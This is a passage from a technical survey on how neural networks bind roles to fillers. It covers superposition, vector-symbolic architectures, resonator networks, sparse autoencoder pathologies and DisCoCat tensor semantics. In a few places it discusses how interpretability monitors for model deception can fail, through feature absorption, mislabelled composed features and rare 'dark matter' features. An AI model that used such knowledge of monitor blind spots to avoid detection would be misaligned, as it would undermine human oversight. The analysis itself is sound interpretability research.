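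Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to limit how many features a network can compute. Specifying which m′ conjunctions to compute, out of all the possible ones, takes at least about m′ log m′ bits, which the parameters must contain. A layer with n neurons has about n² parameters, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, m′ cannot exceed about n²/log n. The layer can store far more features than that, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. The construction by Hänni and colleagues doesn't break the limit on computation, because it computes all the conjunctions and so its parameters don't need to specify which ones.

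For n = 4,096, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. The theorem limits how many different features the layer can compute across all inputs, whereas crosstalk limits how many bound pairs one vector can hold at a time. A network could be near one limit without being near the other.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the construction's advantage over the d^1.5 result to thresholding. The construction rounds the features to clean values after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues pass on approximate ones.

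Evidence that training produces such computation comes mostly from small networks. One toy model, which had to apply the same simple nonlinear function to more inputs than it had hidden neurons, seemed to be an example, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it was not. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a version with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily, and concludes that this version probably is an example. Replacing its learned weights with hand-designed binary codes gave a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained model, which is fairly good evidence that the description is right. Adler and Shavit also cite later work in which one of their techniques, routing inputs to overlapping channels for each output, appeared in small trained networks.

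### Are transformers vector-symbolic architectures?

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that transformers approximately implement role-filler binding. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector kⱼ from each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the value vectors vⱼ that it copies. Dhayalkar treats keys as roles, values as fillers, the weighting as unbinding and the residual stream as the sum of bound pairs. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and contains no experiments.

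Some of the analogy is exact. If the weights were plain inner products, the head's output would be

⟨q, k₁⟩v₁ + ⟨q, k₂⟩v₂ + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …)q

which is unbinding from a tensor product. Real heads also apply a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between the weights and so suppresses weak matches. But this is Smolensky's scheme without the compression that defines a VSA. The keys and values stay at their own tokens, so the network never has to squeeze them into one vector to look them up. Once a head has copied a value into the residual stream, the key is gone. Only the head's own matrix still marks where the value came from, as in the one-matrix-per-position scheme.

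In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) examined the weights of GPT-2 small. They too use "binding" to mean multiplication by a matrix. They found that the word vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, as were the vectors in several weight matrices. They then tried to rebuild each neuron's input weights as a plain sum of word vectors, adding one word at a time as long as the match improved. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the sum had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the neuron's input weights. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include the output vectors of earlier layers, 30% to 50% of neurons reached 0.3.

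These cosines are less impressive than they look. A cosine of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a vector's squared length, and a search through so many words can find a match by chance. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. If the token vectors were random, the 40 closest to an arbitrary target would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, and their sum a cosine of about 0.6. Knittel and colleagues used a more restrictive search, so the right comparison is their own search run on shuffled weights.

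The content of the sums is better evidence. One neuron's list consisted largely of first names, and another's of forms of "to be". In one intervention, switching off a neuron that seemed to promote "to" after certain words made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". All this supports the view that GPT-2's neurons respond to sums of nearly perpendicular vectors, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-2 records which word fills which role.

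Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, do use VSA binding in the strict sense. Their inputs are analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", and they give each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 +1s and −1s. The code for this example is

denmark ∗ krone + mexico ∗ peso

rounded to +1s and −1s. They took the last token's activations from the second half of a language model's layers, condensed them into one vector, and trained a network of 55 to 71 million parameters to turn that vector into the code. Unbinding "mexico" from the output should then give "peso". With only two pairs in 4,096 dimensions, crosstalk is negligible.

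Across six models, with 355 million to 109 billion parameters, the probe ranked the missing word first 83% of the time on average. In 76% of cases it found exactly the last pair, such as Mexico and peso. It found nothing in 12% of cases overall, but in 89.5% of cases for analogies between numbers in the two models analyzed by topic. The language models themselves did much worse. The best gave the right next word 48% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout, the largest, only 8%.

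Bronzini and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models often represent an answer they fail to produce. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned in training that Mexico goes with peso and supplied the answer itself, since the test used a new sentence template but the same word pairs. When the right word was not among Llama 4's top five predictions, the probe still found the pair in 70% of cases, which fits either explanation. The control with shuffled activations shows that the probe uses its input, but not that the input contained "peso". Testing the probe on word pairs left out of training would better distinguish the two explanations.

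Even a perfect score would not show that the language models bind concepts, because the probe's trained network can do the binding. These analogies never pair Mexico with krone, so a bag of concepts is enough for the network to build the right code. The main probe also maps only from activation to code, so researchers cannot check its results by editing the code and watching the model's behaviour. Bronzini and colleagues report separate steering experiments with a two-way version.

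Dhayalkar suggests a better test, which is to measure how well a probe recovers a filler as the number of stored bindings grows. The results can be compared with the curve √(D/N). A falling curve alone would not identify a VSA, because random matrices would produce the same curve.

Commutativity allows a more specific test. Elementwise multiplication by a fixed role vector and convolution with it are both equivalent to multiplying the filler by a matrix, and for either operation the matrices of any two roles commute. McCoy and colleagues' method already fits a matrix Aᵢ for each role. If a network binds by one of these operations and the fitted matrices are invertible, A₂A₁⁻¹ and A₃A₁⁻¹ should commute whatever coordinates the network uses. If they don't, the network may still bind with matrices, but not by either of these operations.

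## Recovering the parts with clean-up memories, factoring and sparse dictionaries

In VSA research, a clean-up memory is the list of known vectors that a reader compares with a noisy, unbound filler to identify it. Matching takes one comparison per candidate, so it requires little compute even for a large vocabulary. It requires much more when the vector is a product of several parts and the reader knows none of them.

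Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, show how such products arise. They store a tree in one vector by binding each leaf to its path from the root, with a permutation ρ to mark each further step down. Unbinding a path gives the leaf at its end, which a clean-up memory can identify. Unbinding a leaf c gives its path instead:

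tree ∗ c = right ∗ ρ(right) ∗ ρ²(left) + noise

A product of random vectors is nearly perpendicular to each of its factors, so we can't identify a path by comparing its product with "left" and "right". The clean-up memory would have to contain the product for every possible path. Pictures of coloured digits present the same problem. Ten digits, seven colours, three heights and three horizontal positions need only 23 vectors, but these form 630 products. Four factors with 100 candidates each form 100 million products.

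### Searching many combinations at once

Suppose s = blue ∗ square, and the reader knows only that the colour is blue or red and the shape is a square or a circle. All vectors consist of random +1s and −1s. Multiplying s by the sum of both colours gives

s ∗ (blue + red) = square + blue ∗ red ∗ square

because blue ∗ blue is all ones. The last term resembles neither shape, so a comparison with the two shapes picks out the square. A single multiplication has tried both colours.

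The resonator network of Frady and colleagues repeats this trick for any number of factors. For s = x ∗ y ∗ z, with a list of candidates for each factor, it works as follows:

1. Set each of the estimates x̂, ŷ and ẑ to the sum of all its candidates, rounded to +1s and −1s.
2. Multiply s by ŷ and ẑ to get a noisy guess at x.
3. Take the inner product of this guess with every candidate for x.
4. Add up the candidates, weighted by their inner products, and round the result. This is the new x̂.
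5. Do the same for y and z, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

If the columns of a matrix X are the candidates for x, steps 2 to 4 amount to

x̂ ← sign(XXᵀ(s ∗ ŷ ∗ ẑ))

The first guess is poor. With 40 candidates per factor, ŷ ∗ ẑ mixes 1,600 combinations, only one of which is right. In 1,500 dimensions, the right candidate for x is then expected to outscore the wrong ones by less than one standard deviation of the noise. But a slightly better x̂ makes the next guess at y less noisy, which improves the guess at z. After some erratic steps, all the estimates usually settle at nearly the same time.

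In *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) ran 5,000 problems of this size, each with 64,000 possible combinations. The resonator network solved all of them, while the standard optimisation methods they compared it with solved about 70%. They define its capacity as the largest number of combinations at which it gets 99% of the factors right, using at most one step per thousand combinations. In simulations with random vectors, capacity was roughly a hundred times that of the competing methods and grew with the square of the number of dimensions, though they have no proof of this growth.

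The network is also not guaranteed to settle. When there are few combinations, it almost always finds the right answer. With more, some runs never settle, but those that do are still right. With too many, the network settles on wrong answers. A user can catch most of these errors by multiplying the proposed factors together and comparing the product with s.

A vector can still contain enough information to identify its factors when a resonator fails to find them. In *How Much Precision Does FHRR Need?* (2026), a resonator using very low-precision vectors failed in all 20 trials with four factors, 32 candidates for each and 1,024 dimensions, but an exhaustive search through the roughly one million combinations still identified the right one. A fairly harmless failure, noted in *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026), is that resonators often settle on two factors with reversed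 signs, which is possible because (−a) ∗ (−b) = a ∗ b.

The length of each list also matters. In step 4, a list acts as a Hopfield network, a memory that pulls a noisy input towards a stored vector. According to *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026), the classical version can hold about 0.138 random vectors per dimension, or about 565 in 4,096 dimensions. That is enough for colours or grammatical roles but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which would need a newer version with much larger capacity.

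### An unknown list, and why sparsity favours combinations

Someone studying a trained network lacks the lists of candidate vectors and the knowledge of the binding operation that the designer of a vector-symbolic system has. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that this creates: finding which entries of a known dictionary are active in an activation, and finding the dictionary itself from many activations. Resonator networks address only the first. An SAE has to solve both, and its training loss determines which dictionary counts as best.

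Suppose a network represents every coloured shape as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, all of length one and perpendicular to each other, so that a blue square is h = blue + square. With two colours and two shapes, two different dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

| Dictionary | Entries | Active per object | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, square, circle | 4 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
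| blue square, blue circle, red square, red circle | 4 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The entry for "blue square", a composed feature, is (blue + square)/√2 because training fixes the length of each entry at one. The dictionary of combinations has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts active entries or adds up their weights, even though the network in this example has no separate direction for blue squares.

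With ten colours and ten shapes, the parts need 20 entries and the combinations need 100, so an SAE may have to learn the parts if it is too small to hold the combinations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to a dictionary with unlimited entries. If two entries are active for one data point, a single entry pointing at that data point can replace them with a smaller total weight. One optimal dictionary therefore has an entry for each data point, so the elementary parts cannot be recovered just by making an SAE bigger.

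In this example, a composed feature labelled "blue square" gives an overseer no more information about binding than separate entries for "blue" and "square" would, even though its label suggests that it does. As in the idealised CLIP, a blue square with a red circle has the same sum as a blue circle with a red square, so the SAE can report the wrong pair at no extra penalty. An SAE entry labelled "the model is deceiving" could mislead in the same way. A label cannot supply binding information that the activation lacks, so the entry has to pass a test on minimal pairs like any other readout.

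### How composition and superposition compete

Composed features need not be a product of the SAE, because a network may have its own reason to store combinations. In an informal note, Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses several ways of encoding coloured shapes in neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, one could use

- 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape,
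- 8 neurons, one for each colour and each shape, or
- 4 neurons, with one of their 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns for each coloured shape.

The eight-neuron code saves space by composition, and the four-neuron code by superposition. Olah argues that these strategies compete for the same patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, m neurons must distinguish 2ⁿ combinations with only 2ᵐ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If features never occur together, m neurons can represent 2ᵐ of them, but then a linear readout can't generally pick out everything blue, and the code treats each coloured shape as an unrelated item. Only the 16-neuron code can represent any set of objects at once, such as a red circle with a blue square.

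A network can mix the strategies when few features are active at a time, because most combinations never occur and their patterns can be used for something else. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Up to constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear method needs about 20,000. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions falls between these figures, so it could contain all the concepts in a form that linear probes cannot read reliably.

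For bound pairs, this suggests that a network has room for a fully compositional code if each activation stores only a few pairs. An activation that summarises a long document would have less room for such a code.

### Echo features and dark matter

Suppose a language has 300 roles and 50,000 fillers. A dictionary of parts needs 50,300 vectors, but a dictionary with an entry for each pair needs 15 million. If one role can be nested inside another, there are 4.5 billion possible triples but still only 50,300 parts. Most of these combinations never appear in text, but a dictionary of combinations still needs an entry for each one that does.

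Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. About 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million active entries. They also found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary to get an entry.

Rare combinations are therefore easy to miss. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They call features that an SAE misses in this way "dark matter". Some of the features a safety team most wants to find are probably of this kind, since a model rarely has reason to represent, say, that it is deceiving an auditor.

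The opposite error is finding one concept several times. If activations have the form x + Ay, an SAE is likely to list a concept's direction v and its transformed copy Av as separate features, so m concepts produce 2m features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. If the network instead compresses an outer product of x and y, up to m² features can appear.

Echo features are also a possible cause of the mismatch between vectors that predict a behaviour and vectors that steer it. Imagine a transformer layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's:

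t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, then after this layer v marks a toxic token and Av marks a token that follows one. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, may learn only Av. Subtracting Av from every token's activation would then leave v in place, even if v has more influence on what the model writes next.

Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that this argument concerns idealised networks, but they also cite suggestive cases from real ones. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, for example, researchers found one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Wattenberg and Viégas propose a sharper test: looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their supposed echoes. Accidental duplicates would not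 share such a matrix.

Lee and colleagues' later probe for OthelloGPT relies on similar shared structure, but they knew the squares and states in advance. An SAE has to find its features without labels.

### Why hierarchies split

A related problem arises when one concept contains another. Let "dog" and l be perpendicular directions of length one, where l carries whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. The activation for a labrador is dog + l. An SAE with entries for "dog" and l would describe it with weights that add up to 2. If the second entry is (dog + l)/√2 instead, that entry alone can describe the labrador with a weight of 1.41, and "dog" stays inactive. A penalty on the sum of the weights is then lower for labradors and unchanged for other dogs, and the dictionary still has two entries.

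The result is a "dog" feature that responds to every dog except labradors. Chanin and colleagues described this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024. In their example, a feature for words starting with S failed to respond to "short". In feature splitting, the general feature disappears. For example, a small SAE has one feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate features for the digits, the letters and other kinds of base64 text.

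Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature can be active only when another one is, whatever the angle between their directions. The proof shows that if "labrador" is never active without "dog", some small change to the features' activity would lower the loss, unless both have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both remove the problem by making the categories mutually exclusive. Absorption is a form of splitting in which one category is "dogs of no other listed kind".

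This result applies to binding. A "model as deceiver" feature can be active only when the text mentions the model, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both it and a "model" feature that responds to every mention. Similarly, if the dictionary has a separate feature for "deceiving about test results", the general "deception" feature may be inactive in those cases, and a monitor that watches only the general feature would miss them.

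It also follows that an SAE without hierarchies is no evidence that the network lacks them. Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of text it was trained on and found no violation of the condition among 14 million pairs of features. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that normally marks French loan words was active so widely in French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Counting violations might therefore be an easy way to detect that a dictionary no longer suits the text.

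### What happens when the true features are known

Dorrell's theorem describes the best possible dictionary, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. On average, four to eight features were active at a time. Some datasets contained many pairs in which one feature occurred only when the other did. No SAE recovered all the features, and none merged such a pair into one entry, although the theory predicts that the best dictionary would.

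The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the data almost perfectly. For a typical true feature, the closest dictionary entry had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and 10 to 28 times as many entries were active as should have been. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recovery and no merger. Since the SAEs failed even when no feature depended on another, hierarchy cannot be the main cause. Plascencia points out that other experiments with artificial data have been more successful, and that these used the plainest type of SAE with unusually many active features. The results still show that good reconstruction is no evidence that the dictionary entries are the network's own features.

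Dorrell's check on GPT-2 doesn't contradict this, because a dictionary can satisfy the condition without being optimal.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used artificial data, but tested the SAEs on new combinations of concepts. During training, for example, concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. The test pairs concept 1 with concept 3, so a readout that detects concept 1 through the presence of concept 2 will fail. The activations are plain sums of concepts, with no roles to bind.

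They compared SAEs with an older approach that searches for the best sparse set of weights separately for each activation. Given the true dictionary, this search reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the method also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

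To find out why, the team kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the separate search. This hardly helped, because the dictionary's directions were badly wrong and no search could find the right weights for them. More training data did not fix the SAEs either. The older approach improved greatly with more data when there were 100 concepts, but with 5,000 its learned directions also had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so no method in the comparison learned large dictionaries well.

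The evidence from real models is weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, average accuracy was 95.8% for the separate search, 94.6% for the SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tasks contain no withheld combinations, because no public natural-language benchmark does. The results show that the separate search is feasible with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that solving for each activation separately does not scale to modern language models, and a dictionary of 34 million entries would indeed be a much harder test.

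### Dictionaries with built-in structure

If the loss rewards the wrong dictionary, one can change the loss or the form of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025. These consist of nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activation using only its own entries. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose entries one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next. Frady and colleagues use the same method to find several objects in one scene. They subtract each object the resonator network finds, then run the network again on what remains.

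Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the entries in layers and assign each one a parent in a lower layer, which can be a general root. An entry can be active only if its parent is. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer:

loss = ‖x̂₁ − x‖² + ‖x̂₁ + x̂₂ − x‖² + …

where x̂₁ is the contribution of the first layer, x̂₂ that of the second, and so on. Take the labrador again, with "dog" in the first layer. If "dog" is active, the first error is ‖l‖² = 1. If it is silent, the error is ‖dog + l‖² = 2, so absorption now has a price.

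Earlier work identified parents by their activity alone, reasoning that a parent should be active whenever its child is. Cao and colleagues show that activity is not enough. A feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", had an apparent child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words too. They therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to align with the direction of the child's concept. By their measures, Tree SAEs find many more coherent pairs than earlier SAEs and reconstruct activations about as well.

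A tree suits kinds and subkinds but not bound pairs. "Model as deceiver" belongs under both "model" and "deceiver", but a tree gives it only one parent. If that parent is "model", nothing connects the entry to "user as deceiver".

Multiplication offers another kind of structure. *PolySAE* (2026) keeps the linear encoder of an ordinary SAE but adds interactions between features to the decoder. With interactions between pairs, the reconstruction becomes

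x̂ = (the sum of zᵢdᵢ over all features) + (the sum of zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ over pairs of features)

so "blue" and "square" can keep their own entries while dᵢⱼ holds whatever is peculiar to blue squares. This removes one motive for composed features. It doesn't provide binding, though. If the encoder returns the same weights for "the model plans to deceive the user" and its reversal, every possible decoder will reconstruct the same activation for both.

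Bilinear autoencoders change the encoder as well. They reconstruct the table xxᵀ, which contains the product of every two entries of the activation x, and their features represent patterns of co-occurrence instead of single directions (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, 2026). That might suit vectors like the summary token that Huang and colleagues studied, where a quadratic probe recovered bindings that a linear probe missed. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct xxᵀ better than ordinary SAEs do, which is a modest result because ordinary SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation itself.

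A dictionary could also take the form of a tensor product. Its weights would fill a table Z with one cell for each filler and role, and the reconstruction would be

x̂ = W(the sum of Z_fr (f ⊗ r) over all fillers f and roles r) + b

With 300 roles and 50,000 fillers, the table has 15 million cells, but training would have to learn only 50,300 vectors and the matrix W. A rare pair would need no examples of its own if its filler and role were both common. The sparsity penalty would no longer favour a dictionary of combinations over the parts, because a bound pair uses one active cell in the table and one active entry in such a dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built SAEs close to this from their fitted formula, but they supplied the fillers and roles themselves. Learning them from unlabelled activations would mean solving for fillers, roles and weights together, and the methods that Barin-Pacela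 and colleagues tested could not reliably learn even a plain dictionary of 5,000 concepts.

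## Words as functions in categorical and lexical-function models

In the schemes described so far, every word contributes a vector, and a general operation combines the vectors. But in formal semantics, some words are functions and others are their arguments, as with Frege's "conquered" and "Gaul". In 2010 two groups of computational linguists applied this division to vector models. They represented nouns as vectors, and adjectives and verbs as matrices or higher-order tensors that act on the nouns.

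### Adjectives as matrices

A red Ferrari is red on the outside and a red watermelon on the inside. Formal semanticists therefore often treat an adjective as a function from noun meanings to noun meanings, but they have no method for constructing that function. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, learn it from text. In their model

p = Bv

where v is the noun's vector, p is the phrase's vector, and B is a matrix that represents the adjective. Unlike in the earlier formula Ax + By, each adjective has a matrix of its own, and "red" no longer needs a vector.

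Common phrases such as "red cover" occur often enough for their contexts to be counted directly. Baroni and Zamparelli did this in a corpus of 2.83 billion words and compressed all the vectors to 300 entries each. For each of 36 adjectives, they used regression to find the 300 × 300 matrix that best turned noun vectors into phrase vectors. To test a phrase, they left it out of the training data, predicted its vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to the prediction. Ideally, the phrase's observed vector would come first.

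| Method | Rank that the best quarter of phrases reached | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 17 | 170 |
| Sum | 27 | 257 |
| Noun alone | 72 | 448 |
| Elementwise product | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| Ax + By, with the same matrices for all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |

The adjective matrices did best, though the sum was not far behind. The poor result for Ax + By suggests that one matrix per position is too rigid for adjectives. But Baroni and Zamparelli trained that model only on phrases with their 36 adjectives. Its inventor, Emiliano Guevara, had earlier tested it with a wider variety of adjectives, and it beat both the sum and the product.

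For 27% of the phrases, the observed vector was not among the 1,000 closest to the prediction. Baroni and Zamparelli suspect that some of the observed vectors were poor. For example, the observed vector for "historical thing" was closest to "different today", while the predicted vector was closest to "historical reality". The model also did worse on rarer adjectives. Each adjective's matrix has 90,000 entries but was trained on between about 200 and 1,300 phrases.

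Baroni and Zamparelli also call their model "too syntax-sensitive" because it would need one matrix for "red" in "the red car" and another, unrelated matrix for "red" in "the car is red".

### A transitive verb worked through

DisCoCat applies the same idea to whole sentences. An adjective takes one argument, so a matrix is enough. A transitive verb takes two arguments and returns a sentence, so it needs an order-3 tensor, a table of numbers with three indices.

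The grammar determines which argument goes where. DisCoCat originally used pregroup grammar, which the mathematician Jim Lambek developed. It gives nouns the type n and sentences the type s. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, in which nʳ cancels an n to its left and nˡ cancels an n to its right. For "the model deceives the user", treating "the model" and "the user" as single nouns, the types are

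n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

Only s remains, so the string is a grammatical sentence.

The same cancellations then tell us how to combine the meanings. Let the noun space have two axes, "machine" and "human", with model = (4, 1) and user = (1, 3). Let the sentence space also have two axes, "alarming" and "routine". The tensor for "deceives" then consists of two tables, one per sentence axis, with a row for each axis of the subject and a column for each axis of the object:

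alarming: rows (0, 1) and (0, 0)

routine: rows (0, 0) and (1, 0)

So a machine that deceives a human is alarming, and a human who deceives a machine is routine. Each cancellation becomes a sum of products over one index, which is called a contraction. If c is the verb's tensor, entry t of the sentence vector is

sₜ = the sum of subjectᵢ × cᵢₜⱼ × objectⱼ over all i and j

which gives

"the model deceives the user": (4 × 3, 1 × 1) = (12, 1)

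"the user deceives the model": (1 × 1, 3 × 4) = (1, 12)

The cosine between the two sentences is only 0.17. With chatbot = (5, 1) and customer = (1, 4), "the chatbot deceives the customer" becomes (20, 1), and its cosine with the first sentence is above 0.99. The model can compute this similarity even if nothing in the corpus describes a chatbot deceiving a customer.

We can also contract one argument at a time. Contracting the verb with "user" leaves a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), which represents "deceives the user". Multiplying this matrix by the model's vector gives (12, 1) again. Like Montague's verb phrase, the matrix is a function whose remaining argument is the subject.

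A tensor product representation keeps the fillers in a recoverable form, whereas contraction discards them to keep the sentence vector small. A subject (12, 1) and an object (1, 1) would also produce (12, 1), so the original subject and object, the model and the user, cannot be recovered from the result. If a network composed sentences this way, its activation for the sentence might show that something alarming had happened but not who had done it.

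### What the functor guarantees

A functor is a map between two systems of operations that preserves how the operations combine. *A CCG-Based Version of the DisCoCat Framework* (Yeung and Kartsaklis, 2021) describes DisCoCat's functor as a translation from a grammatical derivation to a calculation with tensors. It sends the types n and s to vector spaces, compound types to tensor products of those spaces, and cancellations to contractions.

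This guarantees that the sentence's vector depends only on its words and its derivation, which is Montague's requirement applied to vectors. It also puts sentences of every grammatical form in the same space, so any two can be compared. Coecke (2019), in *The Mathematics of Text Structure*, calls this the key feature that Smolensky's architecture lacked.

The functor does not determine the numbers in the word tensors or the meaning of the sentence space. Suppose the sentence space has a single axis, "model" is (4, 1), "user" is (1, 3), and the verb's table has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then "the model deceives the user" gets 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the reversed sentence gets 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. Such a table might suit "meets", but for "deceives" it fails to distinguish who deceives whom, as a bag of concepts would. The grammar assigns the subject and object to different positions in the verb's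 tensor, but the numbers in that tensor determine whether swapping them changes the result.

### The first experiments

To fill in those numbers, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, add up the outer products of all the subjects and objects that a verb has in a corpus. In their example, a corpus that contains only "table show result" and "map show location" gives

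show = table ⊗ result + map ⊗ location

A new sentence is then the elementwise product of the verb's table with the outer product of its subject and object:

sentence = verb ⊙ (subject ⊗ object)

Reversing the subject and object swaps the rows and columns of the second factor, so the result usually changes.

They used the British National Corpus and noun vectors with 2,000 entries. On Mitchell and Lapata's 2008 test with intransitive verbs, their model scored 0.17, the same as the elementwise product. This is unsurprising, because the two methods are nearly the same when the verb has only one argument.

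They then built a test with transitive verbs. It has 200 pairs of sentences, such as "table show result" with "table express result" or "table picture result", and 25 people rated how similar the verbs were in context. The correlations with their ratings were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.05 |
| Verb alone | 0.16 |
| Elementwise product | 0.17 |
| Categorical model | 0.21 |
| Agreement between people | 0.62 |

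The improvement from 0.17 to 0.21 was statistically significant. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh take the higher score on longer sentences as a sign of the model's compositional power. But human agreement was also higher on the second test, at 0.62 compared with 0.40 on the first. As a share of human agreement, the categorical model's score fell from about 43% to 34%.

Both sentences in a pair also had the same subject and object in the same positions, so the test measured whether a model chose the right sense of a verb, not whether it represented who did what to whom. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh acknowledge that existing experiments did not directly measure sensitivity to syntax, and they call for experiments that do.

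### Why full tensors did not scale

If noun and sentence vectors each have 300 dimensions, the tensor for a transitive verb has 300³ = 27 million entries. The tensor for a verb with two objects, such as "give", has 8.1 billion. Each training sentence provides only 300 target numbers, so fitting a transitive verb without further assumptions takes at least 90,000 sentences with different subjects and objects. Few verbs have that many. Most sentences also occur only once, so there is seldom a reliable observed vector to use as the target.

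Researchers responded with smaller tensors, each with a drawback. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh represent a transitive verb as a matrix instead of a three-index tensor. This works only if a transitive sentence is also a matrix, with 2,000 × 2,000 entries, whereas an intransitive sentence in their model is a vector of 2,000 entries. The representations of "the model lies" and "the model deceives the user" therefore have different sizes, and one cannot compute a cosine between them, even though the theory places all sentences in a common space.

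Gogioso (2016), in *A Corpus-based Toy Model for DisCoCat*, cuts the number of entries more drastically by using diagonal matrices, which only rescale each dimension and so need M entries for M dimensions instead of M². Applying a diagonal matrix is the same as elementwise multiplication by a vector, so the adjective is effectively a vector again. All such matrices commute, and an adjective can only narrow down what the noun already describes, which is adequate for "brown fox" but not for "fake gun".

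Grefenstette also developed a faster procedure that ignores some aspects of the relation a verb expresses, and in some experiments it outperformed the procedure it replaced. Perhaps there was too little data for the fuller version to use its extra structure, or perhaps the tests did not depend on that structure.

These models also need a grammatical derivation for each sentence. Eleven years after DisCoCat appeared, Yeung and Kartsaklis reported that no robust statistical parser for pregroup grammar existed. All experiments had used small datasets with simple, fixed sentence forms that researchers entered by hand. Yeung and Kartsaklis rebuilt DisCoCat on combinatory categorial grammar, which has good parsers, and demonstrated the method by converting every sentence of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This removes the practical obstacle, but a parser's mistake still puts a word in the wrong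 place in a tensor.

### From sentences to texts

Coecke lists three flaws of DisCoCat: it does not explain how sentences combine into a text, it gives each word a fixed meaning although meanings change as a text goes on, and it leaves the sentence space undetermined. About the only way to join sentences with DisCoCat's tools is to treat them all as true at once, which Coecke calls a bag of sentences. This loses the order of the sentences, which matters in a recipe for mayonnaise because adding the oil before the egg yolk does not make mayonnaise.

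Coecke's replacement, DisCoCirc, represents a text as a circuit. Each character has a wire that runs through the whole text, and each sentence is a box that changes the states of the characters it mentions. In "Alice is a dog. Bob is a person. Alice bites Bob", the first two sentences change what we know about Alice and Bob, so the third describes a dog biting a person. A sentence's type is given by the wires that enter and leave its box, which fixes the third flaw.

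The circuit resembles a transformer's residual stream, but a transformer keeps a running vector for each token rather than each character, and updates it with each layer rather than each sentence.

Whether a circuit preserves binding depends on its verbs. Coecke considers a kind of verb that only adds one property to the subject and another to the object. "Paints", for example, puts a brush in the subject's hand and changes the object's colour. If "deceives" worked like this, the circuit for a text about two deceptions would not record who deceived whom, the same problem that arises when the tensors for two events are added. Coecke notes that a verb such as "being married to" has to connect the subject's wire to the object's, and the same is true of "deceives".

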